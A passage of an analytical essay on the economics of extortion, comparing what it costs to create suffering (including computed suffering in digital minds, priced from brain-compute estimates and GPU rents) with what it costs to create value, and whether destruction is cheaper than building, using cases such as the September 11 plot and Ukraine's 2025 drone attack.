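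Mathison's work on theories of well-being helps explain why good might have extra requirements. The philosopher L. W. Sumner holds that happiness makes someone well off only if they are informed and autonomous, so a businessman whose family secretly despises him is worse off than he thinks. But Mathison argues that the same rule fails for misery. Romeo wrongly believes Juliet is dead, and his grief is just as bad for him as if she were. Alice can therefore torment a mind with lies, while Bob may have to give a mind a real world to make it well off.

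Gwern raised a related problem with Shulman. If an artificial mind wants the universe to be a certain way and has accurate information about it, the only way to satisfy that mind is to make the universe that way. Gwern thought this would take a great deal of order for any goals we would care about. This is a problem for Bob if he thinks happiness is worth little when it depends on an illusion, but not for hedonium, which needs no accurate information about anything.

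Complex things can be hard to design but easy to copy. A great novel is much harder to write than gibberish, but a page of either costs the same to print. Once somebody has designed a good life, running it again may need little more energy than running a bad one. Creating value then stays harder for Bob than creating harm only if each good life needs more computing, or if he thinks copies are worth less than originals. If he does discount copies, he has to decide whether copies of a tortured mind also matter less. If they do, Alice can't make her threat a million times worse just by running the same program a million times.

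A commenter on Chi's post objected that bad things are complex too. Friendship has hostility as its opposite, and hostility takes just as much effort to describe. Mathison similarly argues that knowledge and achievement have opposites that are bad in themselves, though autonomy does not. But Alice doesn't have to use complicated bads. She will choose whichever bad gives her the most leverage for her money, and Bob will choose whichever good gives him the most value for his. So

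*k* = (most disvalue per dollar from anything Bob hates) / (most value per dollar from anything he wants).

Complicated bads therefore can't lower *k* if a simple one is enough. The objection works only if Bob thinks that simple pain isn't very bad and that real horror requires things like betrayal or the loss of someone he loves. Chi excludes people with this view from the argument.

A cheap good, on the other hand, can lower *k* a lot. Suppose Bob thinks hedonium is worth only a tenth as much as the same amount of happiness in a full human life. If a unit of happiness costs $1 as hedonium and $50 in full lives, he can get the same value by spending $10 on hedonium as by spending $50 on full lives, which reduces *k* from 50 to 10. Similarly, if he thinks there is a 20% chance that hedonium is as good as anything else, and goes by expected value, *k* is no more than 5. The argument from complex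 values therefore gives Alice enormous leverage only over people who are almost certain that simple pleasure is worth almost nothing.

Chi makes a related argument about people who value the satisfaction of preferences. Creating people who crave green cubes and giving them lots of cubes seems a strange way to improve the world, but creating them and withholding the cubes seems bad. If both judgements are right, new cravings can make the world worse but not better, so Bob can't offset Alice's cravings by creating and satisfying some of his own.

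On Mathison's view of desire, failing to get something you want isn't bad in itself, but getting something you are averse to is. This would be a small obstacle for Alice, but she could easily get around it by making minds that hate green cubes and surrounding them with green cubes.

### Equal intensity and unequal weight

Bob might accept that hedonium is good and exactly as efficient as dolorium, but still mind a unit of pain more than he values a unit of pleasure. The first commenter on Shulman's essay took this position. Shulman replied that we have little experience of pleasures as intense as hedonium, and that someone who had felt both extremes would probably give less extra weight to pain.

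Vinding answers that most of us haven't felt the worst suffering either, so learning more about the extremes could change our minds in either direction. He also cites people who say that pain still seems to matter more than pleasures of equal or greater intensity. One of them, the meditator Roger Thisdell, reports many unusually blissful states but argues that pleasure doesn't exist as a positive. A few such reports can't settle what pleasure is worth, and people who haven't noticed anything odd about their pleasures are less likely to write about them. Vinding's main argument, which doesn't rely on intensity, is that relieving suffering is urgent, while nobody is worse off if a happy being never comes to exist.

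Alice doesn't have to know whether Bob's disagreement with Shulman is about facts or morality. Suppose a kilowatt-hour produces either 100 hedons or 100 dolors, and Bob gives each dolor three times as much weight as a hedon, so *k* is 3. He could instead define a dolor as the amount of pain that cancels out one hedon. The same kilowatt-hour then produces 300 dolors with no extra weight, and *k* is still 3. Knutsson dislikes classifying utilitarians by how they would trade hedonium against dolorium, because two people could give different answers through disagreeing about either efficiency or value, but Alice only needs to know the trade.

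Bob's weight for pain may also depend on how intense the pain is. As Knutsson points out, *H* and *D* measure efficiency, not intensity. Hardware that produces the most pleasure per joule might spread it over a huge number of mildly contented minds, and dolorium might do the same with pain. If Bob thinks that intense pain is worse than the same total amount of mild pain, Alice can do better by concentrating the pain.

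Mathison argues for such a view, following the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld. Twelve hours of extreme torture seems worse to Mayerfeld than a lifetime of bleak, lonely, low-level unhappiness. But Mathison doesn't think that twelve hours of euphoria would be better than a lifetime of mild pleasure. Mathison concludes that the badness of suffering rises faster than its intensity, but that the value of happiness doesn't.

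The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because both judgements might only reflect a wider range of intensity in human pain than in human pleasure. An 80-year life contains about 58,000 twelve-hour periods. If torture is 100,000 times as intense as the bleak life, and euphoria is 1,000 times as intense as mild pleasure, both judgements are correct even if badness and value rise in proportion to intensity.

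If Mathison is right anyway, the effect on *k* could be large. Suppose the same energy can run either ten minds in moderate pain or one mind in pain ten times as intense, and Bob thinks badness grows as the square of intensity. The single mind's pain is then ten times as bad as that of the other ten combined. If he values pleasure in proportion to its intensity, he gains nothing by concentrating it. If he also weighs moderate pain and moderate pleasure equally, *k* is 10 even though *H* equals *D*. With pain a hundred times as intense, *k* would be 100. This assumes that intensity rises in proportion to energy. If it rises only as the square root of energy, Alice gains nothing by concentrating the pain.

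Many people are unsure how much extra weight to give suffering, if any. Chi observes that they usually think the worst suffering is either as bad as the best happiness is good, or worse, and very rarely think it is less bad. This uncertainty raises *k*. If Bob thinks weights of 1 and 10 are equally likely and averages them, he will act as if the weight were 5.5.

### How the views combine

If Bob would otherwise spend his resources on making good things, the factual and moral questions combine into

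*k* = (*D*/*H*) × *w* × *c*.

Here *w* is the weight he gives a unit of pain relative to a unit of pleasure. The last factor, *c*, is the energy he needs to produce something he considers good, divided by the energy he would need if he fully accepted hedonium.

If Bob would otherwise make hedonium, doubting that machines can feel doesn't change *k*, because the doubt makes dolorium and hedonium matter less by the same factor. But if he would otherwise spend the money on living people, and thinks there is only a 10% chance that dolorium suffers, *k* falls to a tenth of what it would be if he were certain.

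The table shows *k* for two possible values of each factor. All the inputs are invented, and *c* has the largest effect only because 50 is larger than 2 or 3. If pain were half as efficient as pleasure instead of equally efficient, *k* would be half of what the table gives for *D*/*H* = 1. The last column uses Nash's model and assumes that Bob can afford to pay.

| Efficiency of pain relative to pleasure (*D*/*H*) | Weight Bob gives pain (*w*) | Relative cost of what he considers good (*c*) | *k* | Payment per dollar of harm threatened |
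|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | $0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | $1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | $2.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | $24.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 100 | $49.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 50 | 150 | $74.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 50 | 300 | $149.50 |

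## What it would cost to run suffering minds on computers

Nobody knows how to run a suffering mind on a computer, or even whether a computer could suffer. But computing power has a market price, so we can estimate what running such a mind might cost. If Bob wants to fill computers with happy minds, this price hardly affects *k*, because he and Alice would both pay it. The price matters a great deal if he wants forests or happy people instead.

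### How much computing a brain does

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, asked how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough for a computer to do everything a human brain does, given the right software. His main method is to count signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. He thinks each neuron probably fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Modelling the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 operations, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

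Another of Carlsmith's methods starts from computer vision. A program that recognises ten images a second, about as many as a person can, needs roughly 10¹⁰ operations per second. He guesses that this work uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity, and that fully matching human performance would take a hundred times as much computing. That puts the whole brain at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations per second. He calls some of these inputs "very made-up", but the result falls within the first range.

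Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. Later writers have mostly chosen higher figures. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from his 10¹⁵ and raises it about thirtyfold, arguing that brains are highly efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10¹⁶, but notes that the question has no standard answer.

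Some of the higher estimates rest on different assumptions. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a range of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸, and 6.24 × 10¹⁸ by a second method. The first range is based on every neuron firing as fast as it physically can, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. Carlsmith assumes that neurons fire at least a thousand times less often, so that range is closer to a ceiling than to an estimate of what a working brain does.

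Emulating a brain means reproducing its internal workings, at some chosen level of detail, as well as its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that a moderately detailed human emulation would need a cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, which then had 100,000 chips and a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ operations per second. A 2008 roadmap cited in the report put the requirement anywhere from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on how much biological detail matters.

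If suffering depends only on what a mind can do, Carlsmith's figures apply, but if it requires closely copying the brain's inner workings, the cost could be a hundred thousand times higher.

### What an hour costs in 2026

The Nvidia H100 is a widely rented AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the chip can do up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per second for each watt. It draws 700 watts, so one H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate.

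IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found that renting that chip costs from $1.38 an hour on small marketplaces to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies. The table uses $2.35 an hour throughout, the price that Akash Network, a company that sells computing time, cites for one-year contracts in March 2026.

| Estimate | Operations per second | H100s needed | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
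| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 0.01 | $0.02 |
| Carlsmith, central | 10¹⁵ | 1 | $2.35 |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10¹⁶ | 10 | $23.50 |
| *GATE* | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 32 | $75 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 100 | $235 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, moderately detailed emulation | about 10²⁰ | about 100,000 | $235,000 |
| Carlsmith's unlikely extreme | 10²¹ | 1,000,000 | $2.35 million |

These prices assume that the chips run at their theoretical peak speed, which real programs rarely reach. If a program ran at a third of that speed, every price would triple. But Zanichelli and colleagues think emulations could need a few orders of magnitude less computing if they updated neurons only when signals arrive, which might cut the $235,000 to a few thousand dollars or less.

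If Alice owns a chip that she could rent out for $2.35 an hour, using it for cruelty costs her that income. The rent is therefore a better measure of what she gives up than the cost of owning the chip, which looks lower. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI, or 59 cents an hour over five years of constant use. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* attributes about 40% of a data centre's power to the chips, so a 700-watt chip accounts for 1,750 watts. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that adds 35 cents, for a total of 94 cents an hour before buildings, networking and staff.

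Brain-scale computing would cost about 1.4 cents, $2.35 or $1,229 an hour, based on the low, central and high estimates in Carlsmith's range and rents of $1.38, $2.35 and $12.29 respectively. Alice's $500 would buy about four years of it in the low case, nine days in the central case and 24 minutes in the high case. Most of the spread in prices comes from uncertainty about how much computing a brain does, since that estimate varies by a factor of 10,000 and the rent only by a factor of nine.

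### Where the price is heading

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years and increases about 54-fold in ten years. If chip rents fell at the same rate, prices would be as follows.

| Case | 2026 | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.4 cents | 0.2 cents | 0.03 cents |
| Central | $2.35 | 32 cents | 4.4 cents |
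| High | $1,229 | $167 | $23 |

Projecting ten years ahead from three years of data is risky. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for annual growth is 36% to 66%, which would make computing between 22 and 159 times cheaper by 2036. The growth was also uneven, with almost none until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

Rents have gone up. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes a 40% rise in H100 rents in early 2026 to a surge in demand for AI. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median on-demand rent for the newest group of chips at $5.45 an hour in November 2026, up from $2.12 two years earlier. One of those chips, the B200, is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so at that rent it would cost about the same per operation as an H100 on contract. If demand keeps growing faster than supply, the projected prices for 2031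 and 2036 will be too low.

Brain simulations might also benefit less than other programs from faster chips. They have to keep moving data between memory and processors and between chips, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider a bigger bottleneck than raw speed. Every two years, peak speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of only 1.6 and bandwidth between chips by 1.4. At those rates, ten years would multiply speed by about 240, memory bandwidth by about 10, and bandwidth between chips by about 5.

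Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware also becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, the 35 cents of electricity would fall to about 1.2 cents in a decade. The chip's purchase cost would fall slightly faster, from 59 cents to 1.1 cents. Electricity would then make up a little over half of an owner's basic costs, up from a little over a third today.

Physics does set a minimum. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information uses at least

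(Boltzmann's constant) × (temperature) × ln 2

of energy, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer with the brain's power supply of 20 watts could therefore do at most 7 × 10²¹ operations per second if each operation erased a single bit. Today's multiplier circuits erase many more, which would lower the maximum to about 10¹⁹ and raise the minimum energy to 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation.

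An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, roughly 350,000 times that second minimum. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, closing the gap would take 38 years. A computer at that minimum could run Carlsmith's central estimate on 0.002 watts, and its electricity would cost about a third of a cent a year. In theory, computers could use even less energy by erasing fewer bits. So the laws of physics won't keep computed suffering expensive, although chips and buildings would still cost something.

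### Copying, speed and scale

In an earlier calculation, someone with 2% of the world's resources could in theory claim everything, provided that the harm kept growing in proportion to her spending. Animals don't fit this condition very well, because Alice would have to breed them, house them and wait for them to grow. Programs fit it much better, because once a program exists, each extra copy costs only the computing it uses, and a million copies can start at the same time.

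SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, it could run 1.5 million minds at once at peak speed, for about $3.5 million an hour. It could run 150 million if his low estimate is right, or 15,000 if his high estimate is.

Future capacity could be far larger. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) includes a moderate scenario in which the world's AI chips reach a combined 3 × 10²⁵ or so operations per second by 2050. Someone who controlled 2% of that could run about 600 million minds at 10¹⁵ operations per second each. Shiller thinks computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on how many digital minds people create, and expects demand for them to matter more.

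Digital minds could also run faster than brains. If a program can spread its work over ten times as many chips and run ten times as fast, an hour of its experience costs the same as before but takes six minutes. This doesn't change *k*, but Bob or the police could have very little time to respond once Alice had started. Slow connections between chips would limit how much she could speed up the program.

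It may be unclear how many victims there are. In Shiller's example, a single model running on one cluster of chips holds conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and Bob might count one mind or a hundred. Shiller also cites Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom on the possibility that the scale of welfare differs greatly between minds. If it does, Bob could not tell how much suffering was at stake from the number of individuals or the amount of computing.

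### When cheaper computing raises *k*

Let *h* be the price of an hour of computed suffering, and let *B* be what Bob would have to spend, on the best thing he knows, to make up for it. Then

*k* = *B*/*h*.

Suppose Bob thinks three hours of computed happiness make up for one hour of computed suffering, and an hour of each takes the same computing power (the question of *H* and *D* from the previous section). He must then spend 3*h*, so *k* is 3 whether an hour costs a cent or a thousand dollars. Carlsmith's huge range and any fall in chip prices therefore cancel out.

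Now suppose that Bob cares about living people and could make up for an hour of computed suffering by spending $15 on improving their lives. The $15 is invented, but it shows how much *k* now depends on the price of computing. In the central case, *k* is 15/2.35, or about 6.4. In the low case it is over 1,000. In the high case it is about 0.01, because Alice would spend $1,229 to cause harm that Bob could make up for with $15.

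As computing gets cheaper, *h* falls but the $15 doesn't, so *k* rises. It also rises for a target who wants to protect a rainforest or buy land for a community. Cheaper computing might also lower some of these costs, for instance by speeding up medical research, but land and bodies are unlikely to become 54 times cheaper in ten years.

Bob could eventually limit the damage by changing what he buys. Suppose he values computed happiness less than human happiness, and would want a hundred hours of it to make up for one hour of computed suffering. In 2026 those hundred hours would cost $235, so he would rather spend the $15 on people. But about seven years later they would cost less than $15. He would then do better to buy computed happiness, and *k* would stop rising at 100.

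| What Bob values | *k* in 2026 | *k* in 2031 | *k* in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed happiness, three hours for each hour of suffering | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Human lives, with computed happiness as a poor substitute | 6.4 | 47 | 100 |
| Human lives only | 6.4 | 47 | 344 |

The table uses the central case and Epoch AI's 49% trend. Across that trend's confidence interval, the last figure would range from about 140 to 1,000. In Nash's model, the third Bob would pay Alice $2.70 for each dollar of harm she threatened in 2026 and about $170 in 2036, if he had enough money. Cheap computing therefore exposes people to extortion most if they care what happens to digital minds but see no value in creating happy ones.

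When *k* stays at 3, a $500 threat is worth no more to Alice in 2036 than in 2026. It would cause 54 times as many hours of suffering if Bob refused, but $500 of his own money would also buy 54 times as much happiness.

Cheaper computing lets more people make threats, even if *k* stays the same. If one mind takes 100,000 chips, as in the moderately detailed emulation, the chips alone would cost about $2.6 billion at the 2025 price. Only governments and very large companies could afford that. Ten more years of the trend would reduce the cost to about $48 million, which many more companies and some criminal groups could afford. If one chip is enough, many people can already afford the hardware. Each small threatener could demand only a modest sum, but Bob might face a great many of them.

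### What is missing besides hardware

Running a brain on a computer requires an emulation program as well as a fast enough machine, and brain emulation is still at an early stage. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. No method can yet record every signal from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Models of the tiny worm *C. elegans* reproduce some specific behaviours, and models of the fruit fly's whole brain reproduce the known activity of some circuits.

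Researchers have run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain. *CerebroSim* (2026) cites one with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 chips. Renting that many H100s would cost about $33,000 an hour. But these simulations use greatly simplified neurons, and researchers lack the measurements needed to make a simulation behave like any real person's brain. Even the moderately detailed emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues describe couldn't form new memories.

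The report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), names a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to brain emulation, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Mapping one neuron's connections cost about $16,000 in 1986 and might cost about $1 by 2030. A complete map of a human brain would still cost around $100 billion. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists contributed to the report, says a human emulation is "likely a few decades away".

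Almost no threatener could afford a one-off cost of $100 billion, but somebody else might pay it to advance medicine. Anyone who later obtained the files would then pay only for computing. Small brains are also much cheaper to run. Zanichelli and colleagues think a modern chip could run a fruit fly's brain and a fairly small cluster could run a mouse's. If Bob worries about flies and believes that simulated flies can suffer, threats against him could become affordable long before anyone emulates a person.

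Digital minds also might not be copies of brains. Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s, mostly virtual assistants and companions. But he counts a system as a digital mind if it has enough observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, whether or not it feels anything. So even a large number of these systems would not show that computers can suffer.

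### How doubt about sentience discounts a threat

None of the hardware estimates show whether the computations would produce any feeling. Carlsmith estimates only how much computing power would be enough to perform a brain's tasks, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness aside. Shiller thinks today's AI systems matter morally only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in a way that isn't obvious. The experiments on AI wellbeing in the previous section don't settle the question either, since the models could make the same choices and reports without feeling anything.

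Doubt about whether machines can feel lowers *k* if Bob would otherwise spend his money on living people, but not if he would spend it on computed happiness. If he cares only about human lives and thinks there is a probability *p* that the computed minds suffer, his effective cost ratio is *pk*. The Nash transfer for a threat that costs *x* becomes

(*pk* − 1)*x*/2,

which is positive only if *p* is greater than 1/*k*. With *k* at 6.4, Alice gets nothing unless Bob thinks the chance is above 16%. If he thinks it is 10%, he can ignore her.

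That protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. With *k* at 47, as in the table for 2031, a probability of just over 2% is enough to give Alice some leverage, and with *k* at 344, 0.3% is enough. If prices follow the 49% trend, six years of cheaper chips cancel a tenfold discount for doubt, and about twelve years cancel a hundredfold discount.

Shiller notes that digital minds might have strong desires without many conscious experiences, and that philosophers disagree about whether such desires would give them welfare. If Bob thinks it is bad to frustrate a desire even when nobody feels the frustration, he can be almost certain that a program has no feelings and still want to pay Alice to leave it alone.

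If he reasons by expected value, he also has more to fear from large numbers of cheap programs that probably feel nothing than from one emulation that is much more likely to suffer. Suppose he gives a 1% chance that a program on a single chip can suffer, and a 50% chance that a detailed emulation on 100,000 chips can. Per dollar, the single-chip programs would produce 2,000 times as much expected suffering. He could avoid this by deciding in advance to ignore threats against minds that he considers very unlikely to be sentient. But if he is wrong and Alice carries out her threat, those minds will suffer.

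## Whether destroying is cheaper than building

Alice can threaten to destroy something Bob already has instead of threatening to create suffering. Whether machines can feel doesn't matter to that kind of threat. Many things take years to build and can be ruined in minutes. But some things are harder to destroy than to restore, and the cost of building something affects the threat only if Bob would have to pay it again.

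Take the garden that cost Bob $10,000, that he wouldn't give up for $50,000, and that Alice can poison for $500. If nothing will ever grow there again, he loses $50,000. If he can replant it for $10,000 and would pay another $15,000 to avoid the years of waiting, he loses only $25,000, and the threat ratio falls from 100 to 50. In general,

loss = the smaller of *V* and (*R* + *W*),

where *V* is what the thing is worth to him, *R* is the cost of restoring it, and *W* is what he loses while he waits.

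### Why most changes are for the worse

One argument for a general asymmetry counts arrangements. Ten volumes of an encyclopaedia can stand on a shelf in 3,628,800 different orders, and only one of them is alphabetical. Someone who rearranges them blindfolded will almost certainly spoil the order. In the same way, a pile of bricks and timber can form vastly more heaps than houses, so an undirected change to a house is much more likely to harm it than to improve it. (Gwern's similar argument about pleasure and pain ran into the problem that pain also needs order. A heap doesn't.)

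This shows that a random change will probably do damage, but not how much damage it would do or how much work it would take to undo. Shuffling the ten-volume encyclopaedia might take ten seconds and sorting it a minute. Sorting would then take only six times as long, even though there are 3.6 million possible orders, because the person sorting can read the spines and never needs more than nine swaps. Many valued things also tolerate small random changes, as when a house loses a brick and usually stays standing.

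Attackers don't act at random either, so destruction can be easier than the counting suggests. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) considers whether water might have a destructive form that would spread through the oceans. He points out that the absence of such a form so far doesn't show that it's impossible, because billions of years of chance have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules. Someone who understood water deeply could search for the dangerous ones. Nielsen doesn't think this particular danger is likely. The number of bad arrangements is a poor guide to how hard a deliberate attack would be, because that depends on what the attacker knows.

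### When everything has to go right

The other general argument is that a good thing often needs several conditions to hold at once, so an attacker has to break only one. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, suggests treating the value of the future as a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. They use this model to explain how a future could lose most of its value by accident, but it also applies to sabotage, because pushing one factor close to zero can wipe out most of the product.

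Suppose the value of Bob's town depends on its water, power, food, health and safety. Each gets a score from 0 to 1, and the town's value is the five scores multiplied together. If every score is 0.9, the town's value is 0.59. If Alice then cuts the water score to 0.1, the value falls to 0.066, a loss of 89%, even though the other four scores haven't changed. If the value were the average of the scores instead, the same cut would reduce it by only 18%.

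Suppose each factor cost $20 million to establish and would cost the same to wreck. Building the town cost $100 million, but Alice can ruin it by wrecking one factor for $20 million. Destruction therefore costs a fifth as much as building, even though no single factor is cheaper to wreck than to build. Alice can also choose which factor to attack. If she can disable the water pumps for $1 million, building the town cost 100 times as much as ruining it.

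However, this argument applies to repairs as well. Bob only has to restore the water, which costs him $20 million and brings back everything else. If Alice also had to spend $20 million, Bob loses only as much as she spent, plus whatever the town lost while it had no water. When value is a product of factors, delaying a repair causes large losses, but Alice gains a lasting advantage only if the broken factor is slow or impossible to fix.

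If a world's value is the product of several factors, a world that does badly on one of them has little left to destroy. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of six scores, 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but multiply to only 0.021. Reducing any of the good factors to zero would destroy only that 0.021, while raising the 0.03 to 0.9 would make the world thirty times as valuable. They also calculate that if five factors each take a random value between 0 and 1, the expected product is only about 0.03. If most futures are like that, the best opportunities may lie in repairing a single factor, and threats of destruction would be worth less than in a near-perfect world.

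The model can't represent new suffering as negative value, because multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a result below zero. It also assumes that no factor can replace another, but often one can, as when a town can draw water from wells if its pumps fail.

### What some famous attacks cost

The September 11 attackers' spending is unusually well documented. *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, a staff report by Roth, Greenburg and Wille to the American commission that investigated the attacks, estimates that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000. In the United States, the hijackers spent most of their money on flight training, travel and living expenses. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, so the plot cost at most about $170 per death.

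The size of the financial loss depends on whether one counts only the buildings and aircraft, or also lost business, later security measures and the wars that followed. Each billion dollars of loss adds 2,000 to 2,500 to the ratio of damage to cost, so the ratio is at least in the thousands by any reasonable count.

The cost of the attacks is hard to estimate because it depends on what is counted. 9/11 Commission staff did not count the training camps where al Qaeda selected and trained the hijackers, because the camps existed independently of the plot. Al Qaeda raised about $30 million a year and gave roughly $20 million of that to the Taliban, who sheltered the group. If we count a full year's budget as the cost of the attacks, each billion dollars of loss adds only 33 to the ratio of loss to cost. None of these figures includes the lives of the nineteen hijackers, or the aircraft, which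 other people had built and paid for.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to attack bombers on airfields deep inside Russia. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reports Ukraine's claim that 117 drones damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft and did up to $7 billion of damage "at a fraction of the cost". Others counted fewer losses:

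- US officials thought that about 20 aircraft were hit and 10 or 11 destroyed, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025).
- Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025) cites a NATO official who agreed with Ukraine that about 40 aircraft suffered damage. It also cites a preliminary estimate of $2 billion, which came from an unnamed source speaking to the BBC.
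- The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that satellite images confirmed 15 destroyed aircraft, while drone footage showed up to 23. In a later assessment, The Insider settled on 12 to 14 strategic bombers out of service, at least temporarily, or up to 15% of the known fleet.

If 41 aircraft were worth $7 billion and each was worth about the same, 12 to 14 of them would be worth $2.0 to $2.4 billion, which is close to the BBC's figure. Two billion dollars is $17 million per drone, so the attack did more damage than it cost unless each drone, with its share of the trucks, agents and planning, cost more than that. The planning was considerable, as Ukraine smuggled the drones into Russia over 18 months (American University, 2025).

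The table assumes, purely as a guess, that the whole operation cost $20 million.

| Attack | Attacker's cost | Loss | Loss divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11, plot only | $400,000 to $500,000 | Each $1 billion | 2,000 to 2,500 |
| September 11, with al Qaeda's budget for a year | $30 million | Each $1 billion | 33 |
| Drone attack, lower estimate | $20 million (a guess) | $2 billion | 100 |
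| Drone attack, Ukraine's claim | $20 million (a guess) | $7 billion | 350 |

We can't calculate a ratio of damage to spending for NotPetya, the malware that wiped computers around the world in 2017 and often appears on lists like this, because its makers haven't said what they spent.

For nuclear weapons, whether destroying is cheaper than building depends heavily on who pays for development. Nielsen cites an estimate that a B83, an American bomb with a yield of up to 1.2 megatonnes, cost $4.9 million in 1996. That is about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars, less than the same amount of energy would cost as electricity. But the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. A country that makes thousands of bombs can spread that sum across all of them, while someone who wants a single bomb would have to pay the full cost of development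 or steal one.

Famous attacks are also famous because they worked. Suppose a hundred groups each spend $500,000 on a plot, and one of them does $1 billion of damage while the others fail. The successful plot does 2,000 times as much damage as it cost, but the hundred plots together do only 20 times as much. A group doesn't know in advance whether its plot will succeed, so it should use the ratio for all hundred.

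A high ratio doesn't make someone an extortionist either. The NATO official said the destroyed Russian aircraft had fired over 3,000 cruise missiles at Ukraine. Ukraine therefore gained from destroying them, and would have spared them only if Russia had offered something worth more. Alice, by contrast, would rather not press her button.

### Whether technology makes mass destruction cheaper

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the secret for long. Governments could have banned physics research or confiscated glass, but somebody would still have built bombs. Bostrom expects that such people would have destroyed many cities, and he lists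 extortionists among them.

His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and global cooperation. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of all people, or something equally bad. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

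On Bostrom's account, the danger depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage each one does. He imagines a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. If it is a single small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a germ that can kill billions after one release, civilisation probably wouldn't last more than a few years.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons on an index of deadliness. Scores rise steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons score about the same per dollar,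 and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups do.

This is a good reason to doubt that destruction has been getting steadily cheaper, but a weaker reason to think it won't get cheaper in the future. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a wartime chief of staff who had taught physics and chemistry, said the atomic bomb would never go off. How much lethality a dollar buys also matters less to people who use what others have built, as the September 11 hijackers did. One of Hanson's readers similarly pointed out that people who steal weapons don't pay to develop them.

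In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković questions Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour. He thinks researchers could map possible technologies in advance and find the dangerous ones before anyone builds them. The map would help a government trying to avoid those technologies, but it would presumably help Alice too.

Another critic argues in *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that continued technological progress isn't inevitable. The first point is less reassuring about extortion, because Alice doesn't have to want a catastrophe. She only wants to be paid not to cause one. But if the catastrophe would kill her too, Bob has good reason to doubt that she would carry out the threat.

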